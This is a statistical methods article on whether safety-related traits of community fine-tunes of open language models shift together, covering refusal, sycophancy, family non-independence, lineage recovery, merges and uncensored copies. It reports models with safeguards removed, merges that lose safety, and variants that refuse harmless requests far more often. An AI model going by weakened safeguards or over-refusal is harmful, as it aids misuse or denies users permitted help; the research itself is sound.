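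Small samples are also likely to miss weaker links. With fourteen models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of this size would pass that threshold less than one time in five. These figures assume the models are independent, which is doubtful because seven of the fourteen are versions of Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.2-3B.

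The result also depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Without it, the correlation falls to about −0.47 and is no longer significant. This model had by far the largest gap, at 8.37 standard deviations, but when Messenger repeatedly resampled the prompts, 95 per cent of the results fell between 3.64 and 7.95, below the original figure.

Most of the correlation comes from differences between kinds of model, since instruction-tuned models generally have large gaps and base models small ones. Trait shifts give a different picture. Three of the community variants have their instruction-tuned parents in the sample:

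| Parent | Change in gap (standard deviations) | Change in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −2.34 | +36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.22 | +40 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | −0.12 | +95 |

The variant whose compliance rose most, from 5 to 100 per cent, had the smallest change in the internal signal. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that the signal and the behaviour shift together. Across 20 models, *Safety Direction Adapter* likewise found only a weak link between changes in a similar internal signal and a model's overall losses in safety and ability.

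### Several dispositions in the same variants

*Safety Direction Adapter* comes closest to providing the data needed to answer this question, because it measures several traits in each variant and subtracts the scores of the model the variants started from. Its main sample has nine models in the Llama-3.2-1B family and five in the Qwen3-1.7B family. These include each family's starting model and the original Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had not yet instruction-tuned, so the sample contains seven Llama fine-tunes and four Qwen ones.

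The study used 15 public benchmarks and had three other language models judge the responses by majority vote. It combined the results into four scores, which measure how well a model avoids complying with harmful requests, how well it avoids helping with cyberattacks, how rarely it refuses harmless requests, and its general knowledge and reasoning ability. Higher is better on all four.

All eleven fine-tunes lost general ability, by an average of 9 points. Eight complied with harmful requests more than their starting model did, and three complied less. Every Qwen variant refused more harmless requests, by an average of 20 points, while the Llama variants refused slightly fewer on average.

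The next table gives the correlations that involve harmful requests, calculated from the published changes in scores. The last column combines the two families after subtracting each family's average shift, with approximate 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Avoiding harmful compliance and… | Llama (7) | Qwen (4) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding help with cyberattacks | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) |
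| general ability | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.77 (0.27 to 0.94) |
| accepting harmless requests | 0.07 | −0.96 | −0.54 (−0.87 to 0.14) |

The first row is unsurprising, since helping with a cyberattack is a form of harmful compliance. But excluding one variant that did badly on both measures lowers the Llama figure from 0.80 to 0.36.

One possible reason for the link with general ability is that careless training damages a model in many ways at once, as Jin and colleagues found when they removed the weakest leaderboard variants. Another is that the scores partly measure the same thing, since many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. Eleven variants are too few to distinguish these explanations. The study also deliberately included both safety-related and intentionally unsafe models, which widens the range of scores and probably strengthens the correlations.

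The third row tests the common belief that models which refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. This holds almost perfectly for the Qwen variants but not at all for the Llama variants. Much of the Qwen correlation comes from one variant for function calling (using other software through structured commands). That variant improved by 18 points on harmful requests but also refused harmless ones 30 points more often, so it seems to have become more reluctant in general.

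*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both kinds of refusal in 21 instruction-tuned models from many developers. It compares the models' scores without subtracting a parent model's scores, so any trade-off in its results may reflect differences in how the developers trained their models.

Another reason not to rely on labels is that one Llama-3.2-1B variant in the sample, which was supposed to have no refusals, changed by less than 2 points on each of the four scores. This is unusual for such models. In a large analysis by Sokhansanj that Messenger cites, models with weakened safeguards complied with 74 to 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for the originals.

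### Medical models

Public medical models show whether training for knowledge of a particular field changes a model's safety. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, covers two medical fine-tunes of Qwen3. The smaller model scored 4.50, down from its parent's 5.60, and the larger scored 4.85, down from its parent's 6.40. The drop was greater for the larger model.

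Results for other medical models are mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their parents, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The researchers suggest that training on clinical questions and answers rewards a model for complying, which may make it less likely to refuse. The UltraMedical results suggest that this effect is avoidable.

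Neither study shows that the medical variants that gain the most medical knowledge also lose the most safety. Showing this would require measuring both shifts in many variants, and a handful of pairs is too few.

### Is each disposition a single trait?

Asking whether refusal and another disposition shift together makes sense only if each is reasonably consistent across tests, and refusal may not be. *SafeTune* averages seven benchmarks, and their results for a medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B differed so much that the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion. A correlation between refusal and toxicity could therefore depend on which refusal test the researcher used.

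Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, seems to combine at least two behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests 13 models from five lineages, ranging from base models to finished releases. Every base model already deferred to false claims in a prompt. Base models largely did not abandon an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did.

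Because the two behaviours arise at different stages, a public fine-tune might well change only one of them. A single sycophancy score would then shift modestly without indicating which behaviour had changed. The study did not include community fine-tunes, so this is a guess.

### The UGI Leaderboard

Few public tables cover dispositions, so they are of limited use for getting a larger sample. The *LLM Propensity Evaluation Leaderboard* is meant to track "alignment traits" in the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, but it measures only instruction following and how often a model makes up answers about obscure facts. It was last updated in November 2025.

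The UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard is more useful. It scores community models on their willingness to answer, knowledge, writing and political leaning. The main score measures how much controversial information a model both knows and will provide. The questions are private so that nobody can train a model on them. The leaderboard's maintainer, DontPlanToEnd, was still updating it in 2026.

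In early versions of the UGI leaderboard, some columns were bound to correlate because they shared questions. The test had about 65 questions, nearly all on subjects that models often refuse to discuss. The maintainer confirmed in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10* that the willingness and intelligence scores were each calculated from a subset of the questions behind the main score.

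Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 per cent of such questions but refuses half of them, regardless of whether it knows the answer. It will get 30 per cent right. If someone removes its refusals, its score will double to 60 per cent, even though it has learned nothing. Across many variants, willingness to answer and apparent knowledge would rise together because the test counts refusals as wrong answers.

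The maintainer knew about the problem and told Animus777 in *Intelligent vs Uncensored* that the intelligence score used the questions that correlated most strongly with model size. A user objected in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans* that this was circular, because it would reward large models whether or not they were intelligent. The same user calculated that a single answer could change a model's willingness score by about 0.9 points out of 10, because the score was based on only 11 questions.

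The maintainer then planned to add a political test, a filter to distinguish fine-tunes from merges, and a separate set of intelligence questions that no model would have reason to refuse. The newer table has a "natural intelligence" column. The *UGI Index*, an unofficial ranking, combines that column with the main score and writing, then multiplies the result by willingness. Its formula reflects one user's preferences and doesn't measure how the columns are related.

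Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how the leaderboard's columns covary. DontPlanToEnd keeps the *UGI-Leaderboard* scores in a public file, so the correlations would be easy to calculate. Analyzing trait shifts would take more work, because someone would have to identify each variant's parent and check that both were tested on the same version of the questions.

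## Do models descended from the same base count as separate observations?

Models descended from the same base are only partly separate observations. Every variant of Llama-3-8B started from the same weights, so the variants share most of their knowledge and many of their behaviors. A hundred of them provide less information about language models in general than a hundred unrelated models would. If a study counts each variant as a separate observation, its results will seem more certain than they should, and its main result may depend on a handful of base models.

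Researchers can correct for this when they know how the models are related. The simplest correction, subtracting the parent's score, suits language models better than the more elaborate method biologists use for species. But most uploaders on the Hub don't name a parent, so researchers have to work out much of the family tree from the models themselves.

### Six models from two families

Suppose a researcher tests three variants from each of two families on two traits. The scores are invented.

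| Family | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82 | 58 |
| X | 80 | 60 |
| X | 78 | 62 |
| Y | 42 | 38 |
| Y | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 38 | 42 |

Across all six models, the traits correlate at about 0.97. A standard significance test, which assumes the six models are independent, gives a p-value of about 0.001. But within each family the correlation is −1, because the second trait falls two points whenever the first rises two points.

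The pooled correlation comes almost entirely from the family averages, which are 80 and 60 for X and 40 and 40 for Y. Two points always lie on a straight line, so two averages like these will correlate perfectly whatever the traits are. Pooling gives the wrong sign for the relationship under fine-tuning, and it also overstates the evidence on whether bases that do well on one trait do well on the other, since there are only two bases.

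Researchers in other fields have long faced this problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) traces it to Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that societies with a shared history are not independent cases. Biologists have the same difficulty with species, and linguists with languages. For example, Spanish and Italian can't count as separate evidence about human language if both inherited the feature in question from Latin.

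### How many observations are there really?

Survey statisticians have a formula for the similar case of interviewing several people from each household. If n models come from families of m members each, the number of independent observations with the same precision is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models in the same family, or equivalently the share of total variance that lies between families. The formula comes from the variance of the average score. If the n scores are independent and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. When members of a family are alike, each model's score tends to deviate from the mean in the same direction as the scores of its m − 1 relatives, and the variance of the average grows to σ²/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

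With 600 models in six families of 100 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the models count as about 12 independent observations. Testing ten times as many variants of the same six bases would still give about 12, while 600 models from 60 families of ten would give about 109. A researcher with a fixed budget therefore gains far more from testing new base models than new variants.

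The figure of 12 applies to an average, such as the mean refusal rate of all 600 models, and is only a rough guide for a correlation. If both traits cluster by family with ρ = 0.5 but are otherwise unrelated, the pooled correlation will vary by chance about as much as it would with 600 / (1 + 99 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 23, independent models. If one trait doesn't cluster at all, clustering in the other barely reduces the effective number of models. A correlation within families, which compares each model only with others in its family, could use nearly all 600.

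The formula also assumes that families are the same size and that all relatives are equally alike, but real families are much less regular. Horwitz and colleagues found that 55 per cent of language models with a known ancestry were one step from their base, while more than 5 per cent were at least five steps away. Two models derived directly from the same chat model will usually have more in common than two that share only a distant ancestor.

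The cluster bootstrap does not require a value for ρ. The researcher repeatedly draws whole families at random, recalculates the result each time and measures how much it varies. Ritch used this method to test Spanner, a measure of how closely two models' weights are related. One test took 450 trios, each with an ancestor and two of its descendants on different branches, and checked whether both descendants were closer to the ancestor than to each other.

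They were in 79 per cent of the trios. Treating the trios as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of about 75 to 83. Resampling whole families gave 66 to 85, which is roughly what 70 independent trios would produce.

### How well relatives predict each other's scores

The effective sample size depends on how alike related models are, which varies by trait. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, using 2,934 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and about 21,000 test questions. Their simplest method predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly by averaging its immediate relatives' results on that question.

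A second method, which also uses patterns in the scores, gives every model and every question a short list of numbers. It adjusts the lists until multiplying a model's list by a question's list predicts the known answers. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between a parent's list and its child's keeps the lists of related models similar.

On 200 held-out models, the simple average's predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.52, and the second method's at 0.58. A model's relatives therefore predicted its scores better than its architecture, parameter count and type did, which gave a correlation of only 0.26.

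Tamura and colleagues repeated the test on 143 relatives within one family, Qwen2.5-7B. The second method reached 0.72, but the simple average of relatives fell to 0.37. The average did best on multi-step reasoning (0.61) and graduate-level science (0.43), and poorly on instruction following (0.18). They conclude that fine-tuning changes instruction following a lot and leaves specialised knowledge closer to the parent's level.

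If so, related models are closer to being separate observations for instruction following than for science. This ranking of benchmarks is tentative, though, because the family test used only 18 held-out models. Even if those were independent, a correlation of 0.37 would have a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.71. In addition, more than half of the 143 related models were merges, which have several parents.

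Horwitz and colleagues found much stronger resemblance in a family of about 17,500 Mistral-7B relatives. Only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers predicted each of these scores from those of the model's five nearest scored relatives in the family tree. The predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.89, and their average error was 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline that ignored the tree.

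All of these models had the same base, so the result can't come from differences between base models. Close relatives within a family resemble one another more than distant ones do, so removing what the whole family has in common will leave some dependence among its members.

### Correcting for family membership

Linguists traditionally handled this by choosing a sample in which few languages are related. Macklin-Cordes and Round describe one sample of 50, with no more than one language from each major family. They object that this discards most of the data without making the rest independent, since some languages have distant links that nobody has discovered.

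Ilić and Gignac made a correction of this kind when they thinned the leaderboard, though they did not base it on known ancestry. Keeping only one variant per base would be stricter, but it would make it impossible to study variation within a family, which is the main interest of a study of fine-tuning.

Centring on the family keeps all the models. The researcher subtracts the family's average for each trait from its models' scores. In the example, both families become (2, −2), (0, 0) and (−2, 2), and the correlation becomes −1. Centring uses up one observation per family, so 600 models in six families would leave 594. Jin and colleagues' control for the base model also works at the family level.

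A mixed model estimates the differences between families instead of removing them. It splits each score into parts:

score = overall average + family effect + parent effect + the variant's own deviation.

With two traits, the researcher estimates one covariance for the family effects and another for the variants' own deviations. In the example, the first would be positive and the second negative, so neither pattern would hide the other. The model can also include effects for the developer or the dataset, and it works well with families of unequal size. But it can't make up for a shortage of families. With only six, the correlation between family effects is based on six points and would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

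### Independent contrasts

The biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a more thorough correction in 1985. Two sister species share their history until they split, so the difference between them reflects only what has happened since. Felsenstein's method, independent contrasts, replaces the scores of related species with a set of these differences. The method can also be applied to models.

1. Take two models with the same immediate ancestor and subtract one's scores from the other's, on both traits.
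2. Divide each difference by √(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the lengths of the two branches. A branch's length represents how much change to expect along it.
3. Estimate the ancestor's scores as a weighted average of the two models, with weights 1/v₁ and 1/v₂.
4. Put the ancestor in place of the pair, and lengthen the branch leading to it by v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), because its scores are only estimates.
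5. Repeat until one model is left. A tree of n models gives n − 1 contrasts.
6. Correlate the contrasts for the two traits without subtracting their averages: r = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²). The order of subtraction in the first step is arbitrary, so the average contrast has no meaning.

Suppose the tree has only the top and bottom models of each family above, and every branch has length 1. Each family gives a contrast of (4, −4) / √2, or about (2.8, −2.8). The estimated ancestors are (80, 60) and (40, 40). Their branches are lengthened to 1.5, so the contrast between them is (40, 20) / √3, or about (23.1, 11.5). The correlation across the three contrasts is +0.88.

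The method counts the difference between the families as only one of three observations, but that difference is so large that it still dominates the correlation. If the branches leading to the two families had length 100 instead of 1, a large difference would be less surprising and carry less weight, and the correlation would be −0.58. A researcher who doesn't know the branch lengths may therefore get the sign of the correlation wrong.

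### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Base models trained separately have no common ancestor, so contrasts make sense only within a family, and the troublesome last contrast, which compares families, shouldn't exist. In Ritch's measurements, independently trained models were about as far apart as the scale allows, whether or not they came from the same company.

The common ancestor of two fine-tunes is often still on the Hub, whereas the common ancestor of two species is usually extinct, as Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri point out in *PhyloLM* (2024). A researcher can therefore test the ancestor directly instead of estimating its scores from its descendants, and measure a trait shift as the difference between a fine-tune's score and its ancestor's.

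Branch lengths are harder to estimate. Squared Spanner distance is one candidate, because it grows almost in proportion to the amount of training, at least in the small model Pythia-410M (R² = 0.98). But behaviour doesn't seem to change as steadily. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and measured how far its responses moved from the original model's. The distance was 0.69 after ten problems and only 0.80 after 10,000. A branch length based on the amount of training would greatly underestimate the change over the first ten problems.

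The method also assumes undirected drift, meaning that a descendant is as likely to move up as down on any trait and that separate branches move independently. Fine-tuning has a purpose, so this is doubtful from the start. If v is the variance of the changes and d is a shift that all children of one parent have in common, then

average squared difference between parent and child = v + d²

average squared difference between siblings = 2v.

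Suppose fine-tuning changes a score by d on average, with variance v. With pure drift, d is zero and siblings differ more from each other than a child does from its parent. When d² is greater than v, siblings are more alike. For example, if fine-tuning raises a score by 14 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, the mean squared difference is 296 between parent and child and 200 between siblings.

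Laufer and colleagues found this second pattern in the Hub metadata of the 1.86 million models they studied, rather than in the models' behaviour. Each model's metadata is a short structured record of its licence, languages, task, software library and other tags. The researchers counted the terms in each record, gave extra weight to rare ones, and measured the similarity of two records by the angle between their lists of weighted counts. A similarity of 1 means the records have the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no terms in common.

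The researchers used only links that uploaders had labelled as fine-tuning, so that no model had more than one parent. They sampled pairs from every possible family group of two, three or four models. They had to sample because a parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings. Relatives were more alike than random pairs, and siblings were clearly more alike than parent and child. Two other measures of similarity, and the text of the model cards, showed the same broad pattern.

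Licences changed in about 15 per cent of parent–child links, usually to more permissive ones. Fine-tunes listed fewer languages than their parents and tended towards English alone, and their model cards were about half as long. A licence can change without any change to the weights, and a model may still answer in French after its uploader drops the French tag.

Siblings' metadata and model cards may also match for reasons unrelated to how the models behave. Siblings share a Hub metadata tag that names their parent, which the parent itself lacks, so they will look more alike unless the comparison leaves this tag out. About 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated", so siblings from the same training software will share text even if they behave differently.

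By contrast, in most of Ritch's trios, the two descendants' weights were closer to their ancestor's than to each other's, as expected if drift is undirected. But Horwitz and colleagues note that models trained from one parent with slightly different settings can be closer to one another than to the parent.

Studies of behaviour give better evidence of direction. Jin and colleagues estimated an average gain in instruction following, and *SafeTune* reports a nearly universal drop in refusals. With average shifts like these, it would be a mistake to correlate changes from the parent without first subtracting the average change in each trait. If every variant gained 14 points on one trait and lost 4 on another, that method would give a perfect negative correlation even though no variant differed from the rest.

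The ordinary correlation of trait shifts avoids this because it subtracts the average shift. It works best among children of the same parent, since a grandchild has been through two rounds of training and will have moved further. Comparing these siblings, with a cluster bootstrap for the uncertainty, is simpler than using independent contrasts and doesn't require branch lengths or the assumption that drift is undirected. Some siblings will still be near-repeats, like the eight training runs Ritch found from one uploader, and treating such a set as a single cluster is safer.

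### When the parent is missing

All of these corrections need a family tree. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that over 60 per cent of the tree is unknown, mainly because uploaders don't say which model they started from. Later work often repeats the figure. For example, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes it as the share of Hub models with no documented parentage.

The number is best read loosely. Horwitz and colleagues also report that over 60 per cent of models have no model card, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 per cent. Some models have no parent to name because their developers trained them from scratch. Of the 33,870 parents that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 had disappeared from the Hub, so nobody can now download them from there to calculate a trait shift.

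When a variant's parent is undocumented, a researcher can't subtract the parent's score and may count several close relatives as unrelated models. Researchers have developed two kinds of methods for recovering these relationships. One uses the text that models generate, and the other uses their weights.

PhyloLM belongs to the first kind. It gives each model 128 fragments of text, usually collects 32 short continuations of each, and compares the first four characters. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which two models produce each continuation, their similarity is

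S = Σ(P₁ × P₂) / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²),

and the distance between them is −log S. Suppose there is one fragment with two possible continuations, and the first model chooses them 75 and 25 per cent of the time while the second is evenly split. S is then 0.5 / √(0.625 × 0.5), or 0.89, and the distance is 0.11. A standard algorithm from genetics turns the distances into a tree. For five descendants of Mistral-7B, Yax and colleagues recovered the true tree exactly.

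LLM DNA compares models by their whole responses to 600 questions. A separate model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a random projection compresses all the lists for one model into a single short list. Two models with similar short lists are probably related.

Some methods compare models' weights directly. Horwitz and colleagues combine distances between weights with upload dates, since 99.7 per cent of documented parents appeared on the Hub before their children. They also try to tell whether related models were trained separately from one parent or are successive snapshots of a single training run. Within a run, the snapshots closest in weights are also closest in time.

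modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes, and always samples the same positions so that any two models of the same shape are comparable. Spanner can also compare models with different sizes and vocabularies.

The next table summarises the main tests. AUC is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen related pair as closer than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

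| Method | Tested by | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM DNA | Wu and colleagues | 83 documented pairs and 83 random ones | AUC 0.992 (PhyloLM: 0.788) |
| Spanner | Ritch | 83 parent–child pairs against pairs from different companies or labs | AUC 0.9994 (PhyloLM: 0.912) |
| Spanner | Ritch | Separating 49 known families exactly | 35 (PhyloLM: 20) |
| Weights and dates | Horwitz and colleagues | Naming the parent in three large families | 79 to 85 per cent correct |
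| modelDNA | Bin Adil and Aamir | Choosing the right ancestor from eight | 13 of 13, with no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs |

Recognising that two models are related is much easier than working out the order of descent within a family. The near-perfect scores come from tests in which most unrelated pairs had little in common, and the LLM DNA test used only about 33 pairs at a time. Spanner failed to separate 14 of the 49 families exactly from all other models. Its distance is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models is the parent. If Horwitz and colleagues' method is as accurate on other families, a researcher who relies on it will subtract the wrong parent's score for roughly one variant in five.

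modelDNA's perfect score has a narrower meaning than it seems to. The thirteen models are a small sample, and the eight candidates were mostly base models, so the test was closer to finding the right family than the immediate parent. That is enough for centring on the family but not for calculating trait shifts. One of the thirteen, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a descendant of several Mistral fine-tunes, and the scan could say only that it belonged to the Mistral family.

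No method based on weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The student may pick up the teacher's habits without inheriting any of its weights. In Ritch's comparison, students were as far from their teachers on Spanner as any two unrelated models. They were somewhat closer on PhyloLM, but the estimate was very uncertain because there were only seven pairs.

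PhyloLM's sensitivity to behaviour is a drawback when studying trait covariation. It also placed independently trained models from the same company closer together (median distance 0.78) than models from different companies (1.16). If a researcher groups models by how similarly they write and then subtracts each group's average, the correction may remove some of the covariation the study is meant to measure. Weights are therefore the safer basis for the family tree, even though they don't show what a model has learned from a teacher outside its family.

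## What do merged and quantized models do to the results?

Merged and quantized models can make a few training runs look like hundreds of observations. A merge combines existing models, so its traits often fall somewhere between theirs, and merges of only two fine-tunes can produce a perfect correlation. A quantized copy is nearly the same model as the original, and popular models have far more copies than others. Neither belongs in an ordinary correlation of trait shifts, but researchers can use merges to study how traits depend on weights and 8-bit copies to estimate how noisy a test is.

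### Merges as weighted averages

The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight. If models A and B come from the same starting model and p is A's share, then

merged weight = p × (weight in A) + (1 − p) × (weight in B).

Suppose that a test score changes in proportion to any change in the weights. Each weight then has a fixed sensitivity, the number of points the score moves per unit of change, and a model's trait shift is the sum of its weight changes multiplied by their sensitivities. The merge has p times A's changes plus 1 − p times B's, so

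merge's shift = p × (A's shift) + (1 − p) × (B's shift).

A merge has more than one parent, so "shift" here means the difference from the model that A and B both came from.

Suppose A gained 10 points on one trait and none on another, and B did the reverse, so their shifts are (10, 0) and (0, 10). A merge with 90 per cent of A has shifts of (9, 1), an even merge has (5, 5), and one with 20 per cent of A has (2, 8). The two shifts always add up to 10, so they correlate at exactly −1 however many merges people upload. Only two models were ever trained, so adding 98 merges to the two parents would make the evidence of a trade-off look overwhelming without strengthening it. If the parents' shifts had been (10, 10) and (0, 0), the correlation would have been +1.

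Using more parents helps only a little. If people mix k parents in random proportions that favour none of them, the expected correlation between two traits across the merges is the same as the correlation across the k parents. With five parents and two unrelated traits, that correlation will be stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 39 per cent of the time. Five hundred merges of those parents would reproduce this chance correlation and make the estimate look very precise.

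Merges are common enough to matter. They made up 81 of the 143 Qwen2.5-7B relatives that Tamura and colleagues tested. Horwitz and colleagues found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

Most people merge models with mergekit, which offers several methods besides plain averaging. Slerp follows an arc between two models instead of a straight line. TIES drops each parent model's smallest weight changes and resolves cases where the parents moved a weight in opposite directions. DARE deletes weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that all of these are close to weighted averages. They say slerp's arc is almost straight because the parents are so similar, and the distortions from TIES and DARE largely cancel out over many weights. But their argument covers only the weights, and a model's behaviour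 may not change linearly with its weights.

### Where behaviour leaves the line

The strength of a single trait sometimes varies with how much of a fine-tune is merged into a model. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on dialogues that displayed a high or low level of one personality trait, such as extraversion. They multiplied the weight changes by factors from 0.1 to 2 and added them to the original model. The model's score on a personality questionnaire had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the multiplier.

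When Sun and colleagues added the changes for five traits at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58. They attribute the drop to overlap between the five sets of changes, and randomly deleting some changes with DARE did raise the correlation to 0.65. But the multipliers in this test only went up to 0.4, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even without interference.

Subtraction is a harder test of whether traits are linear in the weights. If they are, subtracting the weight changes that lower a model's openness should raise it. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait changes raised the scores, but all five scores in their table are below the original model's, and openness fell from 4.24 to 3.44 on a five-point scale.

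Their explanation for another problem would also account for this. After subtraction, the models began to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Each set of changes had probably taught the model to talk like a person as well as to display a trait, so subtracting any of them made it talk less like a person. These personality results suggest that subtraction sometimes changes more than the targeted trait, although the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to remove toxic language or stereotyping without harming general language skills.

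Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged base models with their own instruction-tuned versions in steps of 10 per cent. The table gives some of their slerp results for Gemma-3-12B, with the linear prediction in brackets. ToxiGen is a test involving hate speech, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Share of instruction-tuned model | IFEval | MATH (hardest level) | MMLU-Pro | ToxiGen |
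|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 47.5 (48.2) | 43.0 (36.1) | 44.1 (41.1) | 43.3 (64.8) |
| 90% | 76.2 (71.3) | 55.1 (51.9) | 41.4 (40.1) | 58.2 (82.1) |
| All | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 86.4 |

Instruction-following and mathematics scores stay fairly close to the line. They correlate at 0.97 across all eleven models (nine merges and two parents), although the parents differ only in Google's instruction tuning. MMLU-Pro departs from the line in a useful way, since the even merge scores higher than both parents.

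Safety departs from this pattern most. The merge with 90 per cent of the instruction-tuned model follows instructions almost as well as that model but scores 28 points lower on ToxiGen. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar drop, from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. A fine-tune that gained instruction following without safety could have similar scores to these merges, so pooling fine-tunes and merges would hide whether training or merging had separated the two traits.

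The Gemma score stays within 0.1 points of 43.2 from the base model to the even merge, which looks more like a floor than a gradual change. The test may therefore be a poor measure of how the underlying disposition varies over that range.

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two fine-tunes of Gemma-3-1B-IT in equal parts. They had trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-point scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

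| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear prediction for a merge | 38.9 | 44.4 | 86.9 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived merging almost intact, while grading nearly disappeared. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the refusal training, which used about 29 times as many examples as the grading training and changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much. This explains the TIES result well, because TIES favours large changes. It explains the plain averaging result less fully, because averaging halves every change regardless of size and so should halve both shifts if traits are linear.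 When the researchers retrained the refusing model on a sample as small as the grading one, the plain average still refused 58.8 per cent of jailbreaks but graded only 10.5 per cent of requests correctly.

The starting model's 0.3 per cent suggests another reason. Guessing among four grades should give about 25 per cent, so the model was probably not answering in the required form. A reply that opens with a refusal can't also give a grade, so a model can't show both skills in the same reply. The merge may still have been able to tell how harmful a request was.

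Failures of linearity like this can be informative because they can't be detected from the parents' scores alone. They also make it risky to infer a merge's safety from its parents. Choudhary and colleagues cite Hammoud and colleagues (2024), who found that merging aligned models with a single misaligned one could make the result less safe.

### Working out what is in a merge

To compare a merge with the linear prediction, a researcher needs to know which models were merged and in what proportions. Some uploaders publish this information in their mergekit settings. Bin Adil and Aamir recover it from weight fingerprints, small samples of weights that they also use to trace a model's family.

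Fitting the merge's weights directly as a mixture of its parents' weights works badly, because the parents are almost identical. The solution is to subtract the starting model from everything first, leaving only the changes that training made:

merge − start ≈ a₁ × (first parent − start) + a₂ × (second parent − start).

Suppose, as an invented example, that each model has only two weights. The starting model has (1.00, 2.00), the first parent (1.10, 2.00), the second parent (1.00, 2.20) and the merge (1.06, 2.08). The first parent differs from the starting model by 0.10 in the first weight, and the second parent by 0.20 in the second. The merge differs by 0.06 and 0.08, so the parents' shares are 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 and 0.08/0.20 = 0.4. Real fingerprints have hundreds of thousands of weights per type of table, and least squares finds the shares that fit them best.

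For Monarch-7B, a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method estimated shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose shares vary from layer to layer, the method's estimates for the attention layers matched the published curve almost perfectly (r = 0.999).

The method requires a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B off the list, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to one of the model's grandparents. The software also did not certify Monarch-7B as a merge, partly because the training changes in two of its parents correlated at 0.987. That matters less for predicting trait shifts if parents with such similar changes also behave alike.

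Once the shares are known, the researcher can subtract the linear prediction from the merge's measured shifts. If the parents' shifts are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the linear prediction for a 60:40 merge is (6, 4). If the measured shifts are (6, 1), the remainder is (0, −3), and only this remainder is new information. It is best to analyse such remainders separately because they reflect how the models combined rather than what a training run did. A later fine-tune of a merge is an ordinary observation as long as the researcher subtracts the merge's scores from the fine-tune's.

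### Copies of popular models

4-bit quantization rounds each of a model's weights to one of 16 values shared by a small group of weights. Anyone can make a quantized copy with a single command, and several people often quantize the same model in different formats.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed, 8,164 compressed redistributions and 547 merges on the Hub between January 2024 and early March 2026. Excluding the merges, about 70 per cent of these were compressed copies. The counts are of repositories, so even the originals may include some repeated weights.

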